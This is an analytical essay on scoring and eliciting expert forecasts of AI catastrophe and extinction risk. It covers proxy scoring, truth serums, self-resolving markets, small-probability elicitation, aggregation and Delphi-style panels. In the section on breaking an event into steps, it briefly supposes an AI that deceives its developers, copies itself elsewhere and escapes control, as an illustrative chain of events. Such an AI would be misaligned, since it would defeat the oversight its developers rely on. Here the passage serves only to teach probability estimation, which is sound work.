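The forecasts of total deaths, which could be checked, were much too low. The combined median for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was about 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but the actual count had already reached 317,000 by the end of September. Two careful teams could therefore agree closely on which policies were best even though the forecasters as a group greatly underestimated deaths.

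In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of the 19 people who replied admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief. The average difference was only about 15%, but it could be far larger on a subject where forecasters know their colleagues' estimates differ by a factor of 100.

Neither study tested questions that take decades to resolve. Forecasts in the first covered less than four weeks, and those in the second less than 17 months. In their later paper on existential risk, Karger and colleagues project, without data, that accuracy will fall more slowly as forecasts reach further ahead if forecasters predict one another's forecasts than if they predict distant events directly. They expect the quick feedback to make forecasters more careful.

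### Bayesian truth serum

Reciprocal scoring tempts people with unusual opinions to hide them. The economist Drazen Prelec designed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004 to reward such opinions when they are more common than people expect. Everyone answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of the group will choose each answer. Part of the score for choosing an answer is

ln(actual share choosing it / average predicted share)

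where the average is a geometric mean. The rest of the score rewards accurate predictions of the shares. Suppose a panel has to say whether the risk of an AI catastrophe is above 10%. If 30% say yes and the average prediction was 20%, each yes scores ln(0.30/0.20), or 0.41. Each no scores ln(0.70/0.80), or −0.13.

This can reward honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who privately believes the risk is high will expect more people to share that view than a sceptic would. They should therefore expect their honest answer to be more common than the group predicts, which would earn them a good score.

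The argument holds only if the group is large and its members started from the same beliefs, differ only in the evidence they have seen since, and expect each other to be honest. Lehmann notes that real respondents often have very different starting beliefs, as the two camps on AI certainly do. Repeating the survey also removes the incentive to be honest, because once the organiser has published the first round's results, everyone can predict the shares accurately and every answer scores close to zero.

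The evidence for the method is also less direct than it looks, because most experiments didn't explain the scoring and only told people that they would earn the most by being truthful. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and finds that it works well. In one study, people who had to hand over the money gave 44% of their earnings to charity. Those answering hypothetically said they would give 77%, or 47% if they had been told that truthful answers would earn them more.

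A commissioner could give the same instruction without using the formula at all, but the promise may be false, since honesty pays best only if everyone else is honest and the other assumptions hold. Panel members who know the literature would soon notice. It is safer to ask them to be candid and explain exactly how the payments work.

A related method, choice-matching, uses near-term indicators. Suppose people choose between a high and a low estimate of the risk by 2100, and also forecast an AI result due in 2030. The organiser pays them partly for the accuracy of their own 2030 forecast and partly for the accuracy of the 2030 forecasts made by everyone who chose the same estimate. People should then choose the estimate favoured by those who share their view of the world, because they expect those people to forecast best. But this works only if people who disagree about 2100 also make different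 forecasts for 2030. The two sides in the XPT agreed on many short-run questions, so either choice would have paid about the same.

### Proxy and surrogate scores

Proxy scoring omits the second question and scores each forecast against a combined forecast instead of the actual outcome. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) tested this method on data from a large geopolitical forecasting tournament and found it competitive with ordinary scoring when there were few questions.

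Himmelstein (2021) describes two versions. If *f* is a person's forecast and *c* is the crowd's, the first is the squared distance between them. The second is the Brier score the person would expect if the crowd's probability were correct. On a yes-or-no question with the Brier score on its 0-to-1 scale, these are almost the same thing:

*c* × (1 − *f*)² + (1 − *c*) × *f*² = (*f* − *c*)² + *c* × (1 − *c*)

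The last term doesn't depend on *f*, so both versions rank people identically if everyone answers the same questions. If people choose their own questions, the second version penalises those who choose more uncertain ones.

Scoring forecasts against a proxy, such as the crowd's estimate, rewards honest forecasts only if the proxy is unbiased. A forecaster who expects the crowd's estimate to be right on average does best by entering their own belief. But if they believe the probability is 10% and expect the crowd's estimate to be half the true probability, they do best by entering 5%.

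The most relevant recent test is *Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes* (Hege and Kutyniok, 2026), which scored language models' forecasts against a combination of other models' forecasts. These proxy scores correlated strongly with Brier scores based on real outcomes. The proxy scores also predicted the models' future performance almost as well as Brier scores did, and fluctuated less over time.

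How the forecasts were combined mattered a great deal. Simple means and medians could do badly. Averaging the forecasts as log-odds and then extremising the result (moving it further from 50%) worked better. Reciprocal scoring uses a plain median, so anyone running it should at least check on resolved questions whether another target would have worked better. But extremising is dangerous with very small probabilities. Multiplying the log-odds by 1.5 raises 70% only to 78%, but it cuts 1% to 0.1%.

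Lehmann also reports a 2025 study by Atanasov and colleagues on low-probability events. Proxy scoring made forecasts significantly more accurate than no scoring, and worked about as well as the Brier score. This is the best evidence so far that such incentives can help with rare events, but the study had to use events whose outcomes people could check.

Predicting peers' answers may also be a different skill from predicting events. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts on whether computers could have subjective experience, scored participants on two forecasts of the other participants' answers. Accuracy was largely unrelated to participants' beliefs about the subject, although better peer forecasters tended to expect faster growth once digital minds existed. According to the survey report, these forecasters may simply have been good at guessing who else was taking part.

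Surrogate scoring tries to correct for a faulty stand-in. Suppose a stand-in for the truth wrongly reports that an event happened 10% of the time when it didn't, and misses 20% of the events that did happen. A forecaster who entered 30% should get a Brier score of 0.49 if the event happened and 0.09 if it didn't. The organiser instead gives them:

- (0.9 × 0.49 − 0.2 × 0.09) / 0.7 = 0.604 if the stand-in reports yes
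- (0.8 × 0.09 − 0.1 × 0.49) / 0.7 = 0.033 if the stand-in reports no

The average is 0.8 × 0.604 + 0.2 × 0.033, or 0.49, if the event happened, and 0.09 if it didn't. The forecaster therefore has the same incentive as under ordinary scoring, even though nobody sees the outcome.

The stand-in's error rates are hard to know, and *Replication Markets* (2020), which covers forecasts of whether scientific results will hold up, identifies this as the remaining challenge. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes how to build the stand-in from the participants' own forecasts and estimate its error rates. That is plausible for hundreds of similar questions about experiments, but we have no comparable set of AI catastrophes from which to learn how often a stand-in would miss one.

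*WOMAC* (2025), a scoring method for forecasting competitions, avoids the problem by using real outcomes to set each expert's weight in the stand-in. It could help a commissioner rank forecasters on a few resolved indicators, but it can't score their answers about 2100.

### Markets that settle themselves

A prediction market can also work without a known outcome. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes one in which people forecast in turn, seeing all earlier forecasts. After each forecast, the market has a small, fixed chance of closing. When it closes, the last forecast is treated as the truth.

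Each person's payment depends on how far they moved the market towards that final figure. If the previous forecast was *q*, the new one is *f* and the final one is *r*, the payment is proportional to

*r* × ln(*f* / *q*) + (1 − *r*) × ln((1 − *f*) / (1 − *q*))

Someone who moves the forecast from 10% to 20% gains 0.085 if the market closes at 25% and loses 0.077 if it closes at 5%. Someone who repeats the previous forecast scores zero.

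The last few forecasters get a flat fee instead, because someone forecasting just before the close could mislead the person whose forecast sets the payments. Earlier forecasters have less influence on that person, since more people add their own information after them. If a market has a one in 60 chance of closing after each forecast and the last ten people get a flat fee, it would collect 60 forecasts on average, and each person would have about a 15% chance of getting the flat fee.

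Unlike an ordinary market on extinction, this kind of market can close within weeks, which is a major advantage because people can collect their winnings whether the eventual answer is Yes or No. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium if participants are rational and indifferent to risk, share the same starting beliefs, and can infer one another's information from their forecasts. Each person's information must also be independent of everyone else's given the true answer, and must be neither worthless nor overwhelmingly strong.

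AI forecasters badly violate the conditions about shared beliefs and independent information. Many of them read the same essays and follow the same people, so 60 forecasts may contain only a few separate pieces of evidence. If worried forecasters are more active than sceptics, traders will do best by predicting what the worried forecasters will say last. Srinivasan and colleagues say empirical tests are the most important next step. Lehmann describes a market on psychology experiments that the organisers settled at its final prices because the real results were late. Nobody complained, but participants had traded expecting it to settle on the real results, so this doesn't show how they would behave in a market designed to settle at its own final prices.

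Two 2026 proposals would encourage traders to share their evidence. *Collective intelligence in science* recommends a play-money market that has a chat and is settled by a random draw. If the final price is 30%, Yes has a 30% chance of winning. Participants would have a reason to post evidence that moves the price towards their view. However, the argument that they would behave well relies partly on informal reasoning from an ordinary market.

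*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes a market in which the evidence traders submit settles the question. Its main example is deciding which of two language models is better at some task. Traders submit test questions with answers, and once there are enough, the market picks a winner at random, with better odds for the model that got more questions right. This makes sense because the test questions are samples of the task. An argument about extinction in 2100 isn't a sample of anything, so a market on that question would mainly measure which side submitted more arguments that passed the checks.

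### Forecasting a later forecast

Another approach is to score a forecast against what people think a few years later. Astral Codex Ten describes a chain of markets on whether the US will have a larger economy than China in 2100. Traders in a market opening in 2095 would bet on the actual answer. Traders in one opening in 2090 would bet on the 2095 market's price, and so on back to today. Each trader would be paid within about five years.

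Traders can already sell a long-term contract after five years, but the return is often too small to bother with. Someone who knows the right price is 52 cents when the market price is 50 would make 4% over five years. Astral Codex Ten suggests letting people bet on which band the next price will fall into, such as 50% to 55%, so that a small insight can earn a large return.

The chain fails if the question is about extinction, because the last market's price should be near zero, like that of any extinction contract. Traders in the market before it will expect that and also bid near zero, and so will traders in every earlier market, including today's. The chain could instead end with a panel's forecast, say in 2031, but that forecast will exist only if people survive until then. Suppose the risk of extinction is 3% before 2031 and, if people survive until then, 10% between 2031 and 2100.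 The total risk is 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.10, or 12.7%, but the best prediction of the panel's answer is 10%. The organiser has to ask separately about the risk before 2031 and combine the two figures in this way.

A single link of this kind is still useful, because people in 2031 may be better informed and closer to the truth, and the forecast can be scored within a few years. But the question must specify whether forecasters are predicting the event or what people will say about it.

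### How LEAP's vote shares became probabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute confused the two in its November 2025 report on LEAP and had to correct the mistake. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, then asked panellists what percentage of the LEAP panel would, at that date, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, but the institute reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance.

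Two invented panel members illustrate the difference. Nadia thinks rapid progress is very unlikely but expects many of her colleagues to be too quick to conclude that it is happening. Omar thinks it is fairly likely and trusts the panel to recognise it.

| | Nadia | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Own probability of rapid progress | 5% | 30% |
| Share of panel choosing "rapid" if it happens | 80% | 65% |
| Share of panel choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | 20% | 5% |
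| Expected share choosing "rapid" | 23% | 23% |

Nadia's expected share is 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20%, and Omar's is 0.30 × 65% + 0.70 × 5%. Both come to 23%, although she gives rapid progress a 5% chance and he gives it 30%. A reader who saw only their expected shares couldn't work out either probability. A forecaster's expected share is sure to match their probability of rapid progress only if they expect the whole panel to agree and be right.

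The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP used squared error, which rewards people for giving the average share they expect. Under absolute error, the best answer would have been the median, which is 20% for Nadia and 5% for Omar. Omar, who thought rapid progress more likely, would then have given the lower number.

The Institute asked the question this way partly because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true. A forecast about the scenarios themselves might therefore never be scored, whereas anyone can count votes. Karger also argued that the question separates an expert's own opinion from their prediction of what the rest of the panel will think. If an expert will call progress rapid whatever happens, their prediction of their colleagues' answers is still useful. One of the report's authors pointed to research on proxy and reciprocal scoring as a precedent.

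These are good reasons to ask about a future vote, but they don't justify calling the answer a probability. The precedent of reciprocal scoring doesn't justify it either, because there people predict the other team's median probability, while in LEAP they predicted a share of votes.

The Institute changed all three references in the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose rapid progress. It maintained that the effect on its results was small, since this was one of 18 questions and several pieces of evidence supported each main finding. That is fair to the report as a whole, but the corrected figure is still hard to interpret because nobody knows how many people answered the question as written and how many gave their own probability of rapid progress.

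A better survey would ask each person for their own probability of each scenario, and then for the probability that the scenario will get the most votes. On the second question, Nadia would answer 5% for rapid progress and Omar 30%. Readers would learn what people believe from the first question, and the organiser could score the answers to the second in 2030.

### Setting the payments

The same separation should apply to any long-run question. Each panel member should give their own probability first, then predict the other team's median. The commissioner pays a bonus only for the second answer but publishes the first as the panel's forecast. Research for one answer also helps with the other, and nobody loses money by admitting to an unusual belief. If the two answers differ greatly, the panel knows it disagrees with the other team, and the commissioner should find out why.

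A team's overall median forecast on AI risk depends heavily on who is on the team. The organiser can therefore put both worried people and sceptics on each team, and ask members to predict each camp's median on the other team. This rewards each camp for understanding the other, without pushing either towards a compromise that few people believe in.

The bonus should be modest, since a large one encourages conformity. A panel that also forecasts indicators could reasonably be paid mostly through a flat fee, with a prize under a proper scoring rule for indicators that resolve within two years, and smaller prizes for well-argued reasons and for predicting the other team's forecasts. The exact proportions are a matter of judgement.

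The commissioner can also test the intersubjective scores while waiting. In what Karger and colleagues' 2022 paper calls "shadowing", forecasters also predict the other team's median for every question about the world. When the first indicators resolve, the organiser can check whether the people who predicted the other team well also predicted events well, and whether the teams' shared errors all ran in one direction. If the shared errors did run in one direction, the panel's agreement about 2100 deserves less trust. A good result would be reassuring only for forecasts a few years ahead, since *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still lists extending track-record methods to long-horizon questions as an open problem.

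## Eliciting and combining very small probabilities

A panel's forecast of 0.1% is useful only if the panel would have given a different number for a risk of 1%. When probabilities are this small, the format of the question can change the answer more than any evidence about the risk.

### The same people, two answers

Alongside the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. These figures looked reasonable because both fell between the superforecasters' and the experts' medians.

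In a follow-up survey of the same group, the researchers gave examples of unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning (a lifetime chance of 1 in 300,000) or a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then asked people to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median for extinction was now 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower than 5%. The median for extinction caused by AI was 1 in 30 million.

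The follow-up changed the format and added examples at the same time, so we can't tell which change mattered more. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger described a further survey that left out the rarest examples. Several people chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have been badly calibrated, or they may have used it to mean "very unlikely", as other people use 1%. So 1 in 15 million doesn't necessarily reflect what the public believes better than 5% does.

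Asking for percentages does seem to push small estimates up, since people also overestimate small percentages when the answers are known. *Some notes on probability judgement* (2025) discusses a YouGov survey that asked people about the make-up of the population. About 1% of people are transgender, but the median guess was 12%. About 1% of households have incomes above $500,000, and the median guess was 19%.

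People who work on policy can do something similar. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about AI causing extinction and put the chance at about 15%.

People can also overestimate very small probabilities. Morris explains that they usually treat a very small chance as zero, but give it too much weight once asked to think about it, so asking about extinction may itself raise the estimates.

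The effect is probably weaker among experts and superforecasters, because most experts in the XPT had already formed views on these risks and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. But in September 2024, Karger said the Institute had not yet tried the experiment on either group. Even a much weaker effect could matter. If the superforecasters' answers moved only a sixth as far on a logarithmic scale, their median estimate for extinction from AI would fall from 0.38% to about 0.04%.

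Forecasters' track records don't settle how well they can judge very small probabilities. Metaculus doesn't accept forecasts below 0.1%, so nobody can show there that they can tell a 1-in-10,000 event from a 1-in-a-million one. *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), which compares superforecasting with the approach of its critic Nassim Taleb and his colleagues, acknowledges that it is unclear how much superforecasting methods improve judgements of rare, high-impact events. But it also questions how Taleb's side can justify accepting many false alarms to avoid a disaster without tacitly judging how likely the disaster is.

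### What a tenfold error costs

Scoring does little to correct these errors. Suppose the true risk is 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%. Under the Brier rule, the expected penalty for the error is the square of the difference, 0.009², or about 0.00008. The penalty for saying 60% when the truth is 70% is 0.1², or 0.01, about 120 times as large. If forecasters lost $1,000 per Brier point, the tenfold error would cost them 8 cents and the other $10, so they would have little financial reason to do more research on the 1% risk.

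The logarithmic rule is much better at this level. The table shows the expected cost of several errors under both rules.

| True probability | Forecast | Brier cost | Logarithmic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.022 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.00008 | 0.014 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.00008 | 0.007 |
| 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.000000008 | 0.00014 |

Karger and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for existential risk partly because of this sensitivity, but the last row shows that its advantage is limited. The expected penalty for a tenfold error about a 1-in-10,000 risk is only a hundredth of the penalty for the same error about a 1% risk.

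The logarithmic rule also penalises a tenfold underestimate of a 1% risk about twice as heavily as a tenfold overestimate of a 0.1% risk. Some scholars want scoring rules that deliberately penalise underestimates of existential risk more than overestimates. Karger and colleagues object that such rules would reward forecasters for exaggerating and damage the forecasts' credibility. They would rather collect honest forecasts and let policymakers decide how cautious to be.

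Track records also build up slowly under either rule. When events have a true probability of 1%, each resolved question adds an average of 0.014 to the log odds favouring a forecaster who says 1% over one who says 0.1%. Evidence of 20 to 1 requires a total of ln(20), or about 3, which takes about 210 independent questions. But there is a 12% chance that none of the 210 events happens, and the evidence would then favour the forecaster who says 0.1% by nearly 7 to 1.

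The Forecasting Research Institute had only 38 resolved XPT questions in 2025, and most were not about 1% events. Telling a 1-in-10,000 risk from a 1-in-100,000 risk would take about 21,000 questions.

Karger and colleagues propose training forecasters in simulated worlds, where they can practise on probabilities below 1% and learn to recognise systems that might slip out of control. A simulation can produce thousands of outcomes in an afternoon, so participants could check whether the events they rate at 1 in 1,000 happen about once in 1,000 runs. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that a century of research on training gives little reason to expect the skill to carry over easily to real risks.

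### Reference events and comparisons

Researchers can test ways of eliciting small probabilities by asking about rare events whose frequency is known. Karger demonstrated this in the interview by asking Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that someone in the United States would die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing that the chance of dying from lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The right answer is about 1 in 50,000, so hearing one reference probability reduced her error from a factor of at least 20 to a factor of about 1.4.

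This was one person and one well-chosen example. Lightning deaths can be compared with deaths from stings, but nothing is as closely comparable to human extinction. Karger suggests moving towards harder questions in stages, for instance by asking how likely a random person will be to die from lightning 50 years from now. Last year's figures still help with that question, but new technology could make them misleading.

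The Institute began a large experiment on these methods, led by the forecasting researcher Pavel Atanasov. By September 2024, a few hundred people had made forecasts, and some ways of asking were producing more accurate answers than others. Karger cautioned that these results might not hold up and that the team didn't yet know what worked well. He expected reference events spread across the whole range of probabilities to help, but the experiment had not yet shown whether they improved accuracy or just gave people a new number to copy. Atanasov and colleagues' 2025 study of low-probability events, which Lehmann describes, found that incentives can help too.

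The evidence that the method of asking matters is firmer for ordinary quantities. In *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, Goldstein and Rothschild knew the right answers because they controlled the information each participant saw. Participants could be very accurate, but their accuracy depended heavily on how the researchers asked. They were more accurate when they drew a whole distribution on a screen and the researchers calculated the statistics from it than when they stated those statistics directly.

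Karger and colleagues recommend a related technique for risks that vary in size. The organiser can ask what death toll an AI disaster has only a 1% chance of reaching, and then a 0.1% chance, instead of asking how likely one is to kill a million people. The forecaster then estimates the size of the disaster and doesn't have to invent a tiny probability. This doesn't work for extinction, which either happens or doesn't.

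Until better evidence arrives, a commissioner can measure how much the format affects their own panel's forecasts. Everyone could give odds next to a list of reference events with probabilities from 1 in 2 to 1 in 10 million, with about the same number of events in each tenfold band. A randomly chosen half of the panel would see the list without the rarest events. If the two halves have very different medians, the commissioner should publish both, because the difference shows how much the list influenced the forecasts.

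Comparisons between risks may be more stable than the estimates themselves. In the public survey, the median estimate for extinction from AI was 40% of the median for extinction from any cause when people gave percentages, and 50% when they gave odds, even though the estimates given as odds were more than half a million times lower. This is only suggestive, because people may simply have put AI extinction somewhat below total extinction both times.

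Comparing risks can expose a probability that a forecaster doesn't really believe. The chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity this century is usually put at about 1 in a million or less. A forecaster who gives AI a 1% chance of doing so therefore implies that it is at least 10,000 times as dangerous as asteroids. Anyone who considers AI the smaller danger should answer below 1 in a million. The organiser can point out these implications and ask whether the forecaster still agrees.

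### Breaking an event into steps

Forecasters have much more practice with probabilities between 5% and 95% than with very small ones, so it can help to divide an unlikely event into steps that fall in this range. A 0.1% risk might consist of a 20% chance that some dangerous system exists, a 10% chance that it escapes control if it exists, and a 5% chance that it kills everyone if it escapes. Karger and colleagues recommend conditional trees partly because the branches keep the probabilities of compound events from becoming tiny so quickly. Listing the steps also lets other people see where they disagree.

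Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can easily make the answer too low. Suppose a forecaster lists six things that must all happen before AI causes a catastrophe and gives each of them 50%. The product is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. But the forecaster should estimate each probability assuming that all the earlier steps have happened, and people often forget how much that changes the estimates. If AI has already deceived its developers and copied itself elsewhere, the usual defences have failed, so the next failure is more likely. If the first step has a 50% chance and each of the other five has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have occurred, the answer is 0.5 × 0.8⁵, or 16%.

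The list of steps may also describe only one route to the outcome. If there are others, the forecaster has to add their probabilities, which is easy to forget after working hard on one detailed chain. Small errors in the same direction also compound. A forecaster who puts each of six steps 10% too low, say at 45% instead of 50%, gets about half the correct probability.

The opposite mistake is to list everything that has to go right. If survival depends on six safeguards and each has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all six hold is 0.9⁶, or 53%, which leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe. The sceptics and the worried participants in the adversarial collaboration relied on these opposing lists, so how people break up the problem may largely reflect the view they started with.

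A panel can guard against both traps by limiting each chain to three or four steps, writing "given all of the above" next to every step after the first, and adding a line for "any other route". Each member should also estimate the total directly before seeing the product of the steps. If a member's direct estimate is 5% but their steps multiply to 0.2%, either figure could be wrong, and the member should explain which they would change and why.

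### Checks across time and causes

Forecasters' probabilities for different periods and causes must also be consistent with each other. Karger and colleagues give the example of a person who thinks war is less likely over the next three years than in each of those years. Another might think war somewhere in the world is less likely than war in each region. Such mistakes are easy to make with tiny probabilities, because people may use both 0.1% and 0.3% to mean "small".

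For a constant yearly risk *h*, the total risk over *n* years is

total risk = 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ

A forecaster who gives a 1% risk for the next ten years and a 1% risk by 2100 implies that there is no risk after the first decade. If the risk continued at the same rate for 74 years, the total would be about 7%. The forecaster might mean this, since some people expect a short dangerous period followed by safety, but the organiser should ask whether they do.

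The formula can also convert a cumulative risk into a yearly one, as Grilo (2024) did with XPT forecasts in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*. A 1% chance over 74 years is about 1 in 7,400 a year. Some people who are comfortable with the first number may find the second too high or too low, which is useful to learn before the panel publishes anything.

A forecaster's total can also be checked against their estimates for each cause. Suppose someone puts the total risk of extinction at 1%, but separately gives 0.8% to AI, 0.5% to engineered pandemics and 0.3% to nuclear war. If only one of these can be the cause, the total should be at least 1.6%, so the estimates are inconsistent. Support theory, developed by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, predicts this pattern, because naming the parts of an event makes people think of possibilities they overlooked when judging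 the whole. The check doesn't show which number to correct, since the separate estimates may be more complete than the total, or the extra attention may have inflated them.

A consistency check can also miss a very large error. A person who answers 0% to everything is consistent. The public's two pairs of medians are also consistent, since both put the risk from AI below the total risk, yet at least one pair must be wrong by a factor of hundreds or more. Consistency checks are good at catching careless answers, but a commissioner shouldn't treat passing them as evidence that the overall level of the estimates is right.

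### Combining the answers

Suppose five panel members put the risk at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 3% and 20%. Their mean is 4.7% and their median is 0.5%. Converting each probability *p* to odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), taking the geometric mean of the odds, and converting back to a probability gives 0.52%. The commissioner could honestly report a risk of 1 in 21 using the mean or 1 in 200 using the median.

The table shows how each figure reacts when one person's forecast changes or one person leaves.

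| | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original five forecasts | 4.7% | 0.5% | 0.52% |
| The highest rises from 20% to 40% | 8.7% | 0.5% | 0.63% |
| The lowest falls from 0.01% to 0.0001% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 0.21% |
| The lowest falls to exactly zero | 4.7% | 0.5% | 0% |
| The middle forecaster leaves | 5.8% | 1.6% | 0.52% |

The mean is the right choice if each of the five is equally likely to be the one who understands the risk. A one-in-five chance that the true figure is 20% is alarming whatever the others think, and the mean reflects that. If each person's estimates for separate causes add up to their total, the mean estimates also add up to the mean total. The drawback is that the most worried person supplies 4 of the 4.7 percentage points here, so the panel's answer could mostly reflect one person's carelessness or wish to influence policy.

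One extreme forecaster can't easily move the median, which suits a panel whose members may be wrong by factors of a thousand. But the median ignores how high the forecasts above it are. It can also jump when few forecasts are near the middle, as it does when the middle forecaster leaves. The medians for separate causes also may not add up to the median for their total. Suppose Ana gives 3% to AI and 0.1% to pandemics, Ben gives the reverse, and Carla gives 0.1% to both. The median for each cause is 0.1%, but the median total is about 3.1%.

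The geometric mean of odds uses every forecaster's answer and gives a tenfold disagreement near zero as much weight as one between larger probabilities. That makes sense if forecasters can tell such small numbers apart, and averaging on the log-odds scale worked well for the language models in Hege and Kutyniok's study of proxy scoring. With catastrophic risks, however, it gives great influence to the least reliable part of the data. In the third row of the table, changing one person's answer from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million cuts the panel's combined estimate by more than half, and the public survey suggests that many people would make such a change after seeing a different list of examples.

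A single forecast of zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other forecasts are. Grilo found that 7 of 163 XPT forecasters gave exactly zero for extinction from AI by 2100, and 10 of 161 did so for nuclear war. They probably meant "extremely unlikely" rather than "impossible". An analyst can leave the zeros out, but this discards the most sceptical forecasters and so raises the combined estimate. The alternative is to replace each zero with a small number, but the analyst has to make that number up. With 7 zeros among 163 forecasts, using 1 in a million instead of 1 in a trillion makes the combined odds 1.8 times as high. It is better for the form to reject zero and ask for the largest X at which the person would still say "less than 1 in X".

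The commissioner should choose how to combine the forecasts before seeing them, since anyone who chooses afterwards can pick the method that gives the answer they prefer. For a panel like this, the median is a sensible headline figure. The mean should appear next to it, because a large gap between the two shows that a few people see a much greater danger than the rest. The geometric mean is better suited to near-term indicators, where most forecasts are well above 1% and the organiser can check whether it has helped on resolved questions.

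The commissioner should publish every forecast anonymously, because these figures can't replace the forecasts themselves. Five people who all said 0.5% would have the same median as the five above, but a reader should draw very different conclusions from the two panels. The commissioner should also publish the exact wording, the reference events and the number of people who gave each kind of answer. Among the XPT's 88 superforecasters, the highest estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero. Most of that range would look like zero on an ordinary percentage axis, so a chart of these forecasts needs a logarithmic scale. Any zeros should be counted separately, because a logarithmic scale can't show them.

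## Running a structured panel of experts and generalists

In a structured panel, people follow fixed rules to estimate, for example, the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Members first answer alone and write down their reasons. They then see one another's answers, discuss them with a moderator and answer again in private. The organiser combines the final answers using a method chosen in advance. The process takes weeks or months, whereas a commissioner could email the same question to 30 similar people and publish the median the next day.

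The private first answers matter because averaging cancels out errors only when people make different ones. If 16 forecasters make independent errors of the same typical size, the typical error of their average is a quarter of one person's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because everyone heard the most senior member speak first, the average's typical error is 73% of one person's. Once the first answers are recorded, discussion can catch misread questions and supply facts that some members lacked. The written reasons let an outsider judge whether someone revised because of new evidence or because they disliked disagreeing with the group.

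### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's classical model

The RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Panel members answer anonymously, a facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, and members revise their answers over one or more further rounds. They never meet, so rank and eloquence have less influence. In a review of experiments, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than the average of people working separately in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. Delphi groups were also more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties. Many of these experiments used students answering general-knowledge questions, so they are weak evidence about experts forecasting a new technology.

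*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a three-round Delphi study that the MIT AI Risk Initiative ran with 272 experts in late 2025. The experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk anonymously and then saw their peers' reasoning, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The risks overlap heavily, so the panel's answers don't imply a figure that high, but even a 10% chance of catastrophe from a single risk is high for a five-year period.

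LEAP's experts gave much less alarming forecasts a few months later. They put the chance that an AI event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 62%, and the chance that such an event, if it ever happened, would happen by 2031 at one in four. Together these imply about a 16% chance by 2031. MIT's threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher, though its threshold for financial loss was the same and it also counted intangible harms to civilisation. Two large panels can evidently follow sensible procedures and still give readers very different impressions of the next five years.

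In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), members discuss a question between two private estimates. They first research the question alone, then give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contains the truth. They then see everyone's answers under code names, and a facilitator leads a discussion to clarify ambiguous wording and share evidence, without pressing for agreement. Each member then makes a second private estimate, and the organiser usually takes an unweighted average of these.

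Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the IDEA protocol on 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef, with 76 participants in eight groups. The pooled estimates were almost always more accurate than individual ones, and discussion improved both. These events resolved soon enough to score, and the participants could look up past data on the reef. Nobody has shown that discussion helps as much when there is no such data.

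Cooke's classical model, named after the mathematician Roger Cooke, adds a test. Before the real questions, experts answer perhaps ten "seed" questions from their field, to which the organiser knows the answers or soon will. For each quantity, they give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. If an expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true values should fall below their 5th percentile, 45% between their 5th and 50th, 45% between their 50th and 95th, and 5% above their 95th.

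The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. With *N* seed questions, *s* for the share of true values that fell in each band and *p* for the share that should have, the organiser calculates

2*N* × the sum over the four bands of *s* × ln(*s* / *p*)

and looks the result up in a chi-squared table with three degrees of freedom. Two invented experts show how severe this is:

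| Ten seed questions | Below the 5th percentile | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above the 95th | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

Expert B's ranges were too narrow, so six of the ten answers fell outside them. An expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by an information score, which rewards narrow ranges. Even if B's information score were twice A's, A's weight would still be more than 200 times B's. The organiser can also set a minimum calibration score and give no weight to anyone below it.

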